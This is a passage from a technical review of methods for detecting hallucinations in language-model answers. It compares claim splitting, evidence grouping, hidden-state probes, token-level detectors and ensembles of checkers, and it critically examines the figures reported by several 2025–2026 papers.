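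- Review the split. Hu and colleagues had a model look for splitting errors and correct them. On FELM, a set of ChatGPT answers, this raised balanced accuracy with FActScore's splits from 57.9% to 67.0%. Checking the answers whole had already reached 65.3%, so most of the gain only repaired damage.
- Return to the whole claim. Dey and Collomosse (2026), in *The Warrant Gap*, split claims into who, what, when, where, why and how, then checked the evidence for these parts against the full claim again. On short claims from FEVER, splitting cut the accuracy of one 9-billion-parameter model from 88.7% to 61.1%, and the second check brought it back to 78.7%. Over all the cases in which splitting did harm, the second check recovered about half of the loss.

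### When splitting helps and when it hurts

Hu and colleagues tested three splitting methods with verifiers of different strengths. The table shows balanced accuracy. The WiCE statements average about 34 tokens, and the FELM answers average 67.

| Texts | Verifier | No splitting | Best method | Worst method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WiCE | AlignScore | 54.8% | 56.9% | 52.2% |
| WiCE | Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B | 80.0% | 76.8% | 71.1% |
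| FELM | Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B | 56.8% | 59.0% | 56.3% |
| FELM | GPT-4o-mini | 65.3% | 67.3% | 57.9% |

On the short WiCE statements, every splitting method lowered the strong verifier's score. FActScore's method, which splits most finely, lowered it by nine points. The weaker AlignScore improved a little with the same splits, presumably because it is worse at checking several facts at once. On the longer answers, the best method improved both verifiers' scores by about two points.

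Results from *MiniCheck* fit this pattern. When a claim passed only if every fact in it passed, splitting raised AlignScore's average by 1.1 points and lowered MiniCheck-FT5's by 1.4. MiniCheck-FT5 is already trained to check every fact in a claim, so splitting mostly adds chances for error.

Splitting helps little when claims are already simple. *CREDENCE* (2026) reports that it improved accuracy by only 0.2 points on FEVER, whose claims mostly state one fact, but by 25.8 points on complex scientific claims from SciFact. The larger figure is somewhat uncertain because the paper describes two rules for combining the verdicts on the parts, a majority vote and a stricter one.

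Splitting is most useful for a long summary with one wrong detail. On HallDetect's news summaries, the entailment model detected 52% of the hallucinated ones when it judged each summary whole, and at least 96% when it used claims and chunks. The test introduced claims and chunks together, so it isn't clear how much splitting into claims contributed.

Splitting should be riskier when an answer heavily paraphrases its source, because a short fragment gives the verifier fewer clues that two differently worded statements mean the same thing. The evidence for this is thin. HallDetect's precision was lowest on dialogue summaries, which have to reword informal speech, but that may be because hallucinations are rarer there.

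No claim size suits every verifier, so *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) trains a 4.7-million-parameter model to decide how finely to split an answer for a given verifier. The splitter and verifier stay unchanged.

Splitting also works better when each claim comes with its own evidence. Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, using 399 complex rumours from Twitter and a 14-billion-parameter generative model for the final verdict. The model's macro-F1 was 0.564 without splitting. It rose to 0.627 when the model received the separate claims with correct labels and hand-picked evidence for each. With the same labels but the full evidence repeated after every claim, it was only 0.587, a gain that could be due to chance.

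Matched evidence also reduced the effect of wrong labels. When a model predicted the labels of the separate claims, macro-F1 was 0.596 with matched evidence and 0.434 with repeated evidence. People had selected the matching passages here, but a working system would have to find them itself.

### Evidence spread over several documents

Even a single claim can need evidence from more than one passage. *Logic Matters in Lightweight Hallucination Classification for RAG System* (Yang and Huang, 2026) gives the example of the claim that City A is the capital of Country A. One passage describes City A as a capital, and another places it in Country A. An entailment model scores the claim 0.03 with the first passage alone, 0.12 with the second alone, and 0.63 with both.

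Their framework, presented at the ACL conference in July 2026, splits the evidence and regroups it before scoring:

1. It cuts the retrieved documents into pieces of up to 256 tokens and removes sentences from the answer that state no fact, such as questions and opinions.
2. A small encoder turns each piece into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. The framework links pieces that are closer than average.
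3. It finds the shortest route between every pair of pieces and counts how many routes use each link. A heavily used link often connects two clusters of related text.
4. Starting with the busiest links, it merges pieces into groups of up to 1,024 tokens.
5. An entailment model scores the answer against each group. The final score is the average of these scores, weighted by each group's relevance, and the answer passes above 0.4.

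The method uses no generative model, so it is a way to prepare evidence for a discriminative verifier rather than a full hybrid. The smaller version has about 0.5 billion parameters in total. Yang and Huang tested it on HotPotQA-Derived, their own set of 72,391 question-and-answer examples that require two documents. It reached 82.4% accuracy and took 85 milliseconds per answer, while GPT-4o reached 81.2% and took 520 milliseconds. The entailment model alone scored 52.9%, close to guessing.

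The improvement seems to come from grouping. Without it, accuracy on the hardest questions fell from 82.7% to 63.1%. With MiniCheck-FT5 as the scorer, grouping raised accuracy on those questions from 78.3% to 85.0%, but it lowered the accuracy of an 11-billion-parameter verifier by 0.9 points, probably because that verifier could already connect the passages. The comparison with GPT-4o is less convincing. GPT-3.5 scored 43.7% on the same test, which is below chance and suggests a problem with the prompts. GPT-4o's measured time also includes the delay of calling a remote service. On HaluBench, a broader benchmark, GPT-4o scored 87.9% and the small version scored 70.1%.

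Yang and Huang report an F1 of 72.2% on RAGTruth, but this doesn't fit their results for its three parts: 85.8% on question answering, 73.7% on summaries and 41.0% on text written from tables. The figures for other systems imply that the table-based texts contain about three fifths of the hallucinations. The framework caught only 42.4% of the hallucinations in those texts, so its overall recall can't be the reported 69.0%. Pooling the three parts gives an F1 of about 54%, below the 60.3% of MiniCheck-FT5 alone and the 63.4% of a prompted GPT-4 Turbo. The framework's strong results on question answering and summaries don't depend on this total.

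### Comparing claims and evidence as embeddings

Checking every claim against every passage takes a lot of computation when texts are long. *E-Verify* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2025) reduces this computation by converting claims and evidence to embeddings separately. A language model with 0.5 billion parameters splits both the answer and the reference text into single facts, one sentence at a time, and an encoder turns each fact into two embeddings. A very small network then compares a claim with a reference fact, using their first embeddings side by side and the difference between their second embeddings. The difference depends on the order of the two facts, which matters because a detailed fact can support a vaguer one but not the reverse.

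With 30 claims and 100 reference facts, an ordinary entailment model needs 30 × 100 = 3,000 passes. E-Verify's encoder needs 30 + 100 = 130, followed by 3,000 comparisons that take almost no compute. On a set of biographies, E-Verify finished checking in 15.8 seconds, 46 times faster than a version of MiniCheck and 22 times faster than an ordinary entailment model. Splitting the texts into claims with a generative model took 192 seconds, so that step is now the slow one. E-Verify can also store the embeddings of a reference text, which makes it attractive for checking many answers against the same source.

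The tradeoff is lower accuracy on subtle errors. On biographies with simple planted mistakes, such as a changed date, E-Verify classified 86.6% of the facts correctly and MiniCheck-FT5 88.1%. On errors that a language model had made naturally, E-Verify fell to 66.3%, while MiniCheck-FT5 reached 82.9% and GPT-4o 94.8%. Liu and colleagues note that a fixed-length embedding can lose fine details. E-Verify also compares each claim with only one reference fact at a time, so it would have trouble with the Tijuana Stadium claim, because checking it requires both the old capacity and the renovation.

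## Scoring from a generative model's hidden states

A probe avoids E-Verify's loss of fine detail because a generative model processes the evidence and the answer together. A small trained classifier then converts the model's hidden states, the numbers it computes while processing the text, into a score, and the model generates no text. On RAGTruth, this works far better than prompting the same model for a verdict. But the probe, unlike the prompted model, was trained on thousands of labelled answers, and probes often do much worse on material that differs from their training data.

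### From activations to a score

A language model passes text through a stack of layers, usually a few dozen. After each layer it has a list of several thousand numbers for every token, called the token's hidden state. An answer of 200 tokens therefore has 200 hidden states at each layer. Pooling reduces them to a single list, most simply by averaging (mean pooling). If **h** is the pooled list, a linear probe computes

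score = sigmoid(**w**·**h** + *b*)

Here **w** holds one learned weight for each number in **h**, *b* is a learned constant, and the sigmoid is the logistic function σ from Themis's loss. If **h** were (0.5, −1.2, 2.0), **w** were (0.8, 0.1, 0.6) and *b* were −1, the sum would be 0.4 − 0.12 + 1.2 − 1 = 0.48, and the score would be 0.62.

Training changes only **w** and *b*, not the language model, whereas DiVA's training also adjusts the model beneath its regression head. A linear probe therefore takes little compute to train, but it can only use information that a linear function can extract from the hidden states.

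### Grounding Probes

Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026), in *Grounding Probes*, use this method to check answers that a model wrote from retrieved documents. A separate model, the observer, reads the answers. They tested four open models as observers: Qwen2.5 with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters, and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion.

1. The observer processes the retrieved passages, the question and the finished answer in one pass, without generating anything.
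2. The system takes the hidden states from a layer near the middle, keeps those of the answer's tokens and averages them.
3. It rescales the average and compresses it to 512 numbers.
4. A linear probe returns the probability that the answer contains something unsupported. A high score is therefore bad, the reverse of MiniCheck's scale.

Dropping the passage's tokens in step 2 doesn't discard the evidence, because the answer comes last and its hidden states already reflect the text before it. But the system keeps only the first 4,096 tokens of an input, so a long enough document would cause the answer to be cut off. No test input in RAGTruth was that long.

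The training data were 15,090 RAGTruth answers in which people had marked the unsupported parts. Fitting a probe took 14 to 50 minutes per observer on one A100. In cross-validation, averaging over the answer beat using a single token by 10 to 12 points of AUROC, and a middle layer beat the last one by 5 to 8 points. Compression kept the probe from memorising its training examples. Without it, the probe on the 14-billion-parameter observer separated the training answers almost perfectly but reached only 0.801 on the test set, compared with 0.894 with compression. A stronger penalty on large weights worked slightly better than compression, so compression is only one way to limit memorisation.

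Many earlier probes needed the hidden states of the model that wrote the answer, so they couldn't check answers from closed models. A probe can instead use the hidden states of an observer, a separate model that reads the text. This works because whether an answer matches its source doesn't depend on who wrote it, and only the observer's weights need to be open. O'Neill, Chalnev and colleagues (2025) had already put a linear probe on a separate observer in *A Single Direction of Truth*, although Rathmayr and colleagues present this separation as new.

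Using the hidden states of a model other than the one that wrote the text doesn't seem to reduce accuracy much. In *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)*, Mrykhin and Malykh (2026) compared detectors built on several models and found that the one built on the largest model was usually best at judging a given model's answers, even when that model was a different one. In *External Observers May See More Clearly*, Gupta and Buscaldi (2026) found that a detector using a 1.7-billion-parameter observer model could locate the starts of hallucinations in Mistral-7B's text slightly better than one using Mistral's own hidden states. That result comes from one run with 57 hallucination starts, and it held for only some of the classifiers they tried.

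### Results against other checkers

The next table shows results on RAGTruth's 2,700 test answers. F1 measures how well each method detects hallucinated answers at a threshold of 0.5. LettuceDetect is a discriminative verifier that marks unsupported passages, and its training data also came from RAGTruth.

| Checker | AUROC | F1 | Time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B, prompted for a verdict | 0.661 | 0.239 | Measured on another machine |
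| MiniCheck-FT5 | 0.663 | 0.577 | Measured on another machine |
| LettuceDetect-large | 0.864 | 0.792 | 81 ms |
| Probe on Qwen2.5 3B | 0.879 | 0.738 | 60 ms |
| Probe on Llama 3.1 8B | 0.888 | 0.755 | 120 ms |
| Probe on Qwen2.5 14B | 0.894 | 0.763 | 198 ms |

The observer's single pass takes up nearly all of the running time, and the probe itself takes less than half a millisecond. A larger observer helps only a little, so the 3-billion-parameter version provides most of the benefit in less than a third of the time.

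LettuceDetect is the fairest comparison because it was trained on the same benchmark. The best probe ranks answers better than LettuceDetect, with an AUROC 3 points higher, but has a lower F1. Changing the threshold wouldn't close that gap, since no threshold raises a probe's F1 by more than 0.006.

The 23-point lead over MiniCheck-FT5 is weaker evidence, because MiniCheck-FT5 was not trained on RAGTruth and was built to check one claim at a time, not a whole answer. In *Hallucination Detection via Activations of Open-Weight Proxy Analyzers*, Singh, Paudel and Roy (2026) tested a similar design on LLM-AggreFact, which they had kept out of training. Their classifiers use attention patterns and other internal signals from seven observers with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters. The classifiers reached an AUROC of 0.81 to 0.84 on RAGTruth, but their balanced accuracy on LLM-AggreFact was only 67.1%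 to 69.9%, against 75.0% for MiniCheck-FT5. Singh and colleagues attribute this to document length, because they had cut their training documents to 1,200 characters, while documents in LLM-AggreFact average about 3,000. For a buyer with unfamiliar documents and no labels, MiniCheck-FT5 is the safer choice.

### New generators and new subjects

Six models wrote the answers in RAGTruth. The best probe's AUROC ranges from 0.811 on GPT-4's answers to 0.916 on Llama-2-13B's, with an average of 0.857 across the six models. Its AUROC on the pooled answers is higher, at 0.894, because the share of answers with hallucinations varies from 9.3% to 55.8% between models, so a score that partly reflects which model wrote an answer helps to rank the pooled answers. AUROC fell by at most about 0.02 when Rathmayr and colleagues left one model's answers out of training.

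All six models that wrote the text date from 2023, so the probe has not been tested on the errors of current models. Current models may also hallucinate less often. The probe's F1 fell to 0.40 on answers by GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, about one in ten of which contained a hallucination, so checking a reliable model would require a new threshold.

Scores fall further on new datasets. On HaluEval, a collection with planted errors, the probes scored 0.837 to 0.943 on question answering but only 0.643 to 0.704 on summaries, even though RAGTruth also contains summaries. The question-answering scores may be high partly because the test is easy. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) reached 0.98 on a HaluEval sample by comparing the wording of the answers, without access to a model's internals.

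*PARALLAX* also reports the strongest evidence against probes. Most of its 22 detection methods were close to chance on RAGTruth, including supervised probes at 0.46 and 0.47. Sample size probably explains much of the conflict with *Grounding Probes*. *PARALLAX* used 500 answers and set aside a fifth for testing, and a probe with thousands of weights can easily memorise the 400 or so left for training.

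A probe can perform little better than chance on a subject it wasn't trained on. Mrykhin and Malykh trained probes on two of three question sets (trivia, school mathematics and medical exams) and tested them on the third. Linear probes scored between 0.51 and 0.57. Adding a few learned vectors to the model's input, which had helped on familiar questions, raised the score to 0.63 on trivia but made little difference on medicine and lowered it on mathematics. *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (2026) reports a consistent drop in performance on new subjects across six subject areas and five models. A company should therefore expect to label answers from its own field before it relies on a probe.

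### Asking the same model for a verdict

To see what the hidden states add, Rathmayr and colleagues also asked each observer model whether any part of the answer was unsupported, and used the probability of "Yes" as the score. Prompting gave AUROCs of 0.418 to 0.728, while probes on the same models reached 0.879 to 0.894, a gap of at least 0.166 for every observer. Both methods take one pass through the same model, so the probe clearly recovers information that is lost in the prompted verdict.

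The size of the gap is less certain. Rathmayr and colleagues tried only one prompt, and Llama's score of 0.418 is worse than guessing, which suggests that the prompt didn't suit it. The probe also had the advantage of 15,090 labelled examples, while the prompted model had none. When Rathmayr and colleagues instead trained probes on general question-answering data without evidence, the probes scored 0.642 with the 3-billion-parameter observer and 0.662 with the 14-billion one, below the same models' prompted verdicts of 0.661 and 0.728. Those probes differed in other settings too, but the result suggests that suitable labels account for much of the gap.

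Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026), in *Opening LLM Judges*, ran a closer test on a different task, choosing the better of two answers. On LLMBar, where the worse answer is deliberately made to look better, the verdicts of 50 judges agreed with people 45.6% of the time. Probes on the same judges' hidden states reached 84.6%. Much of that came from a shortcut, since always choosing the shorter answer would have scored 79.9%. After Mukherjee and Sitaram removed the influence of length and other surface features, the probes still reached 68.6%, compared with 50.7% for probes trained on shuffled labels. The hidden states therefore held some information about quality that the verdicts didn't reflect.

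The advantage is smaller on ordinary tasks. Across eight benchmarks, probes averaged 72.1% and verdicts 62.5%, and on JudgeBench the two were almost equal. Probes gave no advantage when judges graded one answer at a time against a rubric, a task closer to fact-checking than choosing between two answers.

Training the judge can also recover the lost information. With the same number of labels, a simple probe raised average accuracy from 55.0% to 63.4%, while light fine-tuning of the judge raised it to 72.4%. Full fine-tuning of a 24-billion-parameter judge reached only 65.9%, compared with 75.3% for the probe, but Mukherjee and Sitaram hadn't tuned the fine-tuning settings. A probe can therefore improve on an untrained judge's verdict with little compute, though a well-trained judge may do better.

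### CORTEX

A single score for a long answer doesn't show which words are wrong. Furumai, Haruta and colleagues (2026), in *CORTEX*, score every token by having an open model read the answer twice, once with the reference documents and once without. For each token *i*, the system subtracts one hidden state from the other:

Δ**h**ᵢ = **h**ᵢ with references − **h**ᵢ without references

If the references support a word, adding them should change its hidden state in a recognisable way. But a word can also depend on the references indirectly. Suppose an answer says, "The stadium holds 3,000 people, so 5,000 won't fit." The figure 3,000 comes from the document, but "won't" follows from figures already in the answer. Those figures are present in both readings, so adding the document may hardly change "won't", and a classifier might mistake it for an invention. CORTEX therefore computes a second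 quantity:

**c**ᵢ = Δ**h**ᵢ − sum over earlier answer tokens *j* of (αᵢⱼ × Δ**h**ⱼ)

The attention weight αᵢⱼ measures how much token *i* draws on token *j*. A small neural network takes Δ**h**ᵢ and **c**ᵢ and returns the probability that token *i* is hallucinated.

The last step smooths the scores, because people usually mark whole phrases as wrong. It sets the probability that neighbouring tokens have the same label to 0.993, then computes a new probability for each token using every possible sequence of labels. If three tokens in a row score 0.9, 0.3 and 0.9, the middle score rises to about 0.97. However, smoothing can merge two separate errors and flag the correct words between them.

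Furumai and colleagues report average precision, which summarises precision over all levels of recall. On the question-answering part of RAGTruth, a baseline with nearly random predictions scored an average precision of 0.05. The table averages results over three open models. SAPLMA is an older probe on hidden states, and RAGLens selects a small set of features from them.

| Method | RAGTruth, raw | RAGTruth, smoothed | HalluRAG, raw | HalluRAG, smoothed |
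|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAPLMA | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| RAGLens | 0.44 | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| CORTEX | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.71 | 0.75 |

The paper's main comparison is between smoothed CORTEX scores and raw scores from the other methods, and CORTEX leads by 13 points on RAGTruth. When all three methods are smoothed, CORTEX leads by 5 points on RAGTruth and only 1 on HalluRAG. HalluRAG has labels for whole sentences rather than words, which favors smoothed scores.

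CORTEX can also judge a whole answer by its highest token score. On the 900 question-answering responses in RAGTruth's test set, this gives an AUROC of 0.891 to 0.908, while Rathmayr and colleagues report 0.858 to 0.870 for their probes on the same part of the benchmark. The two methods use different observers, and CORTEX was trained on word-level labels, which carry more information but cost more to collect. Even with the second reading, feature extraction, training and testing on 5,934 answers took only about 20 minutes on one A100, or 0.2 seconds per answer.

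### FLaG

A linear probe applies the same weights to every answer, although a wrong date and a logical contradiction may leave different traces. Ye, Li and colleagues (2026), in *FLaG*, give their detector 64 groups, each with its own weights. The detector combines pooled hidden states with statistics on how probable the model found each word. It then measures how well an answer fits each group and merges the groups' scores:

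score = log(sum over groups of (fit with the group × e^(group's score)))

The fits add up to 1. A high score means the answer is probably true. The formula gives higher group scores more weight than a plain average would. If an answer fits two groups equally well and its scores from them are 2 and −3, the result is 1.3, whereas a plain average would be −0.5.

Across four question-answering datasets, two of which supply a passage with each question, the detector's average AUROC was 76.3% on Llama-3-8B and 73.6% on Qwen2.5-7B. A linear probe scored 71.3% and 68.0%, and asking the model to assess its own answer gave 67.3% and 54.8%. With one group instead of 64, the detector's average on Llama fell to 72.6%, so grouping accounts for most of its lead over the linear probe on that model.

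It is less clear that the groups correspond to types of error. Training used only true-or-false labels, and Gemini 3 Flash wrote the descriptions of the groups, such as "pseudo-history" and "constraint failure", afterwards by summarising examples from each. FLaG's developers didn't check whether people would sort the errors in the same way. So far, the evidence that the groups make the classifier more flexible is stronger than the evidence that they give users a reliable explanation of an error.

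## Combining the scores of several checkers

FLaG merges the scores of 64 groups inside one detector, which all depend on the same hidden states. A hybrid can also merge the outputs of separate checkers, such as a language model's uncertainty about its own answer and an entailment model's comparison of that answer with a document. Merging takes almost no computation. Whether it improves the verdict depends on how often the checkers are wrong about the same claims and how much their accuracy differs.

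### The arithmetic of shared errors

If two checkers each judge 80% of claims correctly and their errors are independent, both are wrong on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of claims. A selector that always picked a correct checker when there was one would therefore reach 96% accuracy. If both checkers were wrong on 13% of claims instead, the same selector would reach only 87%.

| | Independent errors | Both wrong on 13% |
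|---|---|---|
| Both checkers right | 64% | 73% |
| Only one right | 32% | 14% |
| Both wrong | 4% | 13% |
| Accuracy if the selector picks at random | 80% | 80% |
| Accuracy if it picks the right checker three times in four | 88% | 83.5% |
| Accuracy if it always picks the right one | 96% | 87% |

A selector can only help where the checkers disagree, and shared errors shrink that area from 32% of claims to 14%.

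Averages of scores follow a similar rule. If two scores are equally noisy, with variance s², and their errors have correlation r, then

variance of the average = s²(1 + r) ÷ 2

With independent errors the variance halves, and the typical error falls by 29%. With a correlation of 0.8 the variance is still 0.9 s², and the typical error falls by only 5%. A second model with much the same training data as the first therefore adds little, even if it is just as accurate. Adding more of them doesn't help much either, because the variance of an average of k such scores is

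s² × (r + (1 − r) ÷ k)

which never drops below r × s². At a correlation of 0.5, two scores bring the variance down to 0.75 s² and ten bring it to 0.55 s².

Real panels of language models seem to be about that redundant. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) tested 32 models as judges on three language-inference tasks. When scored only on whether they matched the reference label, the 32 judges were equivalent to between 1.97 and 2.23 independent votes. If every pair of judges were equally correlated, that correlation would be near 0.5 by the formula above.

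Li and colleagues also looked for better panels of five and seven judges. They started with the most accurate individual models and replaced at most two. The models they removed were among the six most accurate, and the replacements ranked 15th or lower. These swaps raised accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 points and their measure of diversity by 25% to 56%. Replacing redundant strong models with weaker ones can therefore be worthwhile, though accuracy rose much less than diversity.

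Asking one model the same question several times is the extreme case of redundancy. Xue, Greenewald and colleagues (2025), in *Verify when Uncertain*, found that detectors based on such repeated answers already perform nearly as well as their information allows. Comparing the model's answers with those of a different model raised that limit.

### When a weaker checker drags down the vote

The variance formula assumes equally noisy scores. If the second score is noisier, a plain average can be worse than the first score alone. At a correlation of 0.5, this happens once the second checker's typical error is about 30% larger than the first's.

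Voting has the same weakness. For each of five types of error, *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) had the three best decision models vote on whether a response contained that error. The table shows each voting model's balanced accuracy.

| Type of error | Best member | Second | Third | Majority vote against the best member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
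| Contradicts known facts | 78.9% | 77.8% | 75.0% | About 1 point higher |
| Invents facts | 82.7% | 80.7% | 79.9% | About 1 point higher |
| Conflicts with the supplied source | 82.7% | 82.5% | 75.8% | Lower |
| Contradicts itself | 73.3% | 69.0% | 67.0% | Lower |
| Violates instructions | 71.1% | 64.5% | 62.5% | Lower |

The vote helped where the weakest model was within four points of the best, and hurt where it was more than six points behind. Five cases are too few to establish a cut-off, but a vote can hurt because two weaker models can outvote the strongest one. A developer who wants a vote can call the third model only when the first two disagree. This gives the same verdicts as calling all three, and Liu and colleagues found that it roughly halved the cost.

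Two checkers are complementary only if they rank responses differently, and equal scores don't show whether they do. At detecting conflicts with the supplied source, Perplexity's Decider and the much more expensive GPT-6 Sol both scored 82.7%. Decider missed 31.5% of the hallucinated responses and wrongly flagged 3.2% of the others, while Sol missed only 5.9% but wrongly flagged 28.8%. They must disagree often, but this may be only because they use different thresholds. If both ranked the responses in the same order, a combination could do no better than one of them with an adjusted threshold.

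Jev and GPT-6 Astra were about equally accurate on Do Rosario and Atef's claims but made partly different errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), though, reports that language models often repeated Jev's mistakes when grading against rubrics. The best four-judge jury beat the most accurate single judge by 1.0 to 2.3 points, depending on the setting.

### Adding uncertainty to a verdict from retrieved evidence

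Pairing checkers that use different information from each other is more promising. Su, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unification of Hallucination Detection and Fact Verification for Large Language Models*, combined signals from the model that wrote an answer with verdicts from checkers that look up evidence.

Retrieval-based checkers and uncertainty scores fail for different reasons. One retrieval-based checker rejected the correct answer that the actress Taylor Momsen played Cindy Lou Who when it found no passage about her. An uncertainty score doesn't depend on retrieval, but it can reflect uncertainty about wording rather than facts. It flagged a correct answer that John Ford directed *Stagecoach*, apparently because the model could have phrased the rest of the sentence in many ways.

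To compare the signals on the same answers, Su and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B answer 500 questions from each of six sets. A 32-billion-parameter model labelled the answers with the correct answer and supporting documents in front of it. Four students who reviewed 1,602 labels agreed with at least 97% of those in either class. The combined score is a weighted sum:

hybrid score = λ × uncertainty score + (1 − λ) × verifier's score

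Both scores rise with the likelihood of an error, and λ was 0.5 throughout. The table below gives AUROCs averaged over the six question sets. The uncertainty score is the entropy of the model's word predictions, adjusted for length. The BERT verifier is a small discriminative classifier that reads passages retrieved from Wikipedia, and the prompted verifier is a language model that does the same task by generating text.

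| Checker | Llama's answers | Qwen's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty alone | 0.715 | 0.661 |
| BERT verifier alone | 0.719 | 0.651 |
| Uncertainty + BERT verifier | 0.769 | 0.702 |
| Prompted verifier alone | 0.618 | 0.684 |
| Uncertainty + prompted verifier | 0.705 | 0.727 |
| Prompted verifier, uncertainty as a fallback | 0.790 | 0.725 |

Adding checkers' scores with equal weight is safe only when the checkers are about equally good. Uncertainty and the BERT verifier are almost equally good, and their sum scores four to five points higher than either alone. The prompted verifier is ten points weaker than uncertainty on Llama's answers, and summing those two is slightly worse than using uncertainty alone. On Qwen's answers, where the two are closer in performance, their sum gains more than four points.

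The last row uses a fallback rule instead of a sum. The verifier can output "supported", "contradicted" or "not enough information", and the system uses the uncertainty score only in the third case. On Llama's answers, this beats the sum of the same two signals by more than eight points. Most of that gain comes from one dataset, PopQA, where the verifier alone scored 0.487, uncertainty alone 0.585, their sum 0.539 and the fallback rule 0.809. Most of the errors probably came from forcing the verifier to give verdicts without evidence, and averaging couldn't remove them. On Qwen's answers, the fallback rule and the sum performed equally well.

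Su and colleagues write that their hybrids consistently beat the individual methods. The best hybrid did so in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and question set. But they tried five hybrids, and each came first at least once, so a user would have needed to see the results to pick the best one. A fixed hybrid of uncertainty and BERT beat both of its components in eight of the 12 combinations.

They also measured how complementary the methods were. When an internal signal was paired with a retrieval-based verifier, exactly one of the two was right on 42.8% of answers. A perfect selector would have beaten the better member of these pairs by 14.4 points on average, compared with 11.8 points for two internal signals and 10.2 for two retrieval-based verifiers. Mixing the two kinds therefore raised the maximum possible gain by three or four points. The 42.8% figure overstates the benefit because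 it includes all the answers that only the stronger member got right.

A weighted sum also needs scores on a common scale. If one checker's scores all lie between 0.45 and 0.55 and the other's lie near 0 and 1, an equal-weight sum will rank claims almost exactly as the second checker does. In *Cost-Effective Hallucination Detection for LLMs*, Valentin, Fu and colleagues (2024) deal with scale separately by calibrating each answer's score after computing it.

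### Adding a diffusion model's reconstruction

Gautam, Talreja and Jha (2026), in *The Energy of Falsehood*, published in February, take their generative signal from a text diffusion model, which learns to recover sentences from noise. They trained it only on true claims from FEVER. To check a claim, they add noise to its embedding and let the model rebuild the sentence. The idea is that a true claim comes back unchanged, while "the Roman Empire fell in 2020" might come back with the year 476. An entailment model then measures how strongly the rebuilt sentence contradicts the original, and the system combines this with a direct score:

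hybrid score = λ × entailment score + (1 − λ) × (1 − contradiction after reconstruction)

λ is again 0.5, and here a high score means the claim is probably true. HOVER, the other test set, contains claims that require facts from several Wikipedia articles. Each test had 500 true and 500 false claims.

| Signal | FEVER (AUROC) | HOVER (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| Distance between original and rebuilt embeddings | 0.541 | 0.589 |
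| Contradiction after reconstruction | 0.640 | 0.566 |
| Entailment score | 0.710 | 0.525 |
| Hybrid | 0.725 | 0.566 |

On FEVER, the hybrid's AUROC is 1.5 points higher than the entailment score's. With 1,000 claims, each AUROC has a margin of error of about three points either way, and the paper reports no paired test that might show whether the two differ. On HOVER, the hybrid only matches its own reconstruction signal and does worse than the raw embedding distance, the crudest of the four measures. Gautam and colleagues emphasise the hybrid's four-point lead over the entailment score on HOVER, but the entailment score is barely better than guessing there.

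The entailment model was also given no evidence and compared each claim only with the sentence "This is a true statement". A verifier given a relevant passage would be far stronger, and these results don't show whether combining it with reconstruction would help. The diffusion step takes about 143 milliseconds per claim, compared with 76 for the entailment model.

### An entailment check on a language model's verdicts

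R2VC (September 2026) uses a generative model to propose verdicts and a discriminative model to choose among them. It labels each claim "true", "false" or "uncertain" without being given evidence.

1. The system retrieves 24 passages from Wikipedia.
2. An 8-billion-parameter language model writes 16 candidate verdicts with short justifications and citations. Each candidate sees a different random selection of 16 passages.
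3. An entailment model compares the claim with every passage that a candidate saw, and a formula turns the results into a score for that candidate.
4. A logistic regression converts this score and several other signals, such as how many candidates agree, into a probability that the verdict is correct. The system returns the most probable verdict, or "uncertain" if either number is too low.

The formula in step 3 is the weighted sum

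score = 0.6 × E + 0.2 × V − 0.3 × max(0, C − E) + 0.1 × L + 0.1 × A − 0.1 × (1 − M)

E is the highest entailment probability among the passages, and V is the average of the six highest. C is the highest contradiction probability. L is 1 if the language model's label matches the entailment model's. A measures whether the candidate cites the passages with the strongest entailment, and M is a rough measure of how closely the claim's text matches the passages. For the true claim that Christopher Nolan directed *Inception*, illustrative values of E = 0.95, V = 0.60, C = 0.03, L = 1, A = 1 and M = 0.9 give a score of 0.57 + 0.12 − 0 + 0.1 + 0.1 − 0.01 = 0.88, above the threshold of 0.55.

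Reversing a candidate's verdict while keeping the same passages and citations changes its score by at most 0.1, so the formula mainly selects the candidate with the best evidence. It also cannot give a high score to a correct "false" verdict, because a refuted claim has low entailment and high contradiction. The score would fall far below 0.55, and the system would answer "uncertain". Such a system could not reach the accuracy that *R2VC* reports, so the software presumably treats "false" verdicts differently from the printed formula.

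One comparison on FEVER holds the retriever and the language model fixed and changes only what happens afterwards:

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One candidate | 74.54% |
| 16 candidates, the language model's own probabilities choose | 75.87% |
| 16 candidates, majority vote | 78.11% |
| 16 candidates, entailment model chooses | 80.30% |
| Full system with the logistic regression | 84.71% |
| Full system with the correct documents supplied | 86.80% |

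Choosing by entailment beats a majority vote by 2.2 points, and the logistic regression adds another 4.4. FEVER has a "not enough information" class, so part of the second gain may come from changing doubtful verdicts to that label. The entailment model takes 0.025 seconds per candidate and the language model takes 1.26, so nearly all of the 20 seconds per claim goes into generating the 16 candidates.

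Combining checkers doesn't help when they all use the wrong evidence. In a manual review of 250 errors, retrieval failures were the most common, often because the passages described a different person or thing with a similar name. The system was most overconfident in these cases. Still, supplying the correct documents raised accuracy by only 2.1 points, so retrieval can't explain most of the remaining errors.

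Qwen3-8B with R2VC scored 83.44%, compared with 63.65% for the larger Qwen3-14B alone, but the comparison was uneven because Qwen3-14B had no evidence. With retrieved passages, Qwen3-14B reached 67.85%, though it still lacked R2VC's training on more than 300,000 labelled examples. The paper also cites scores from other publications of 86.4% for Llama2-70B and 89.2% for GPT-4, both above R2VC's best result in the table with the 8-billion-parameter model.

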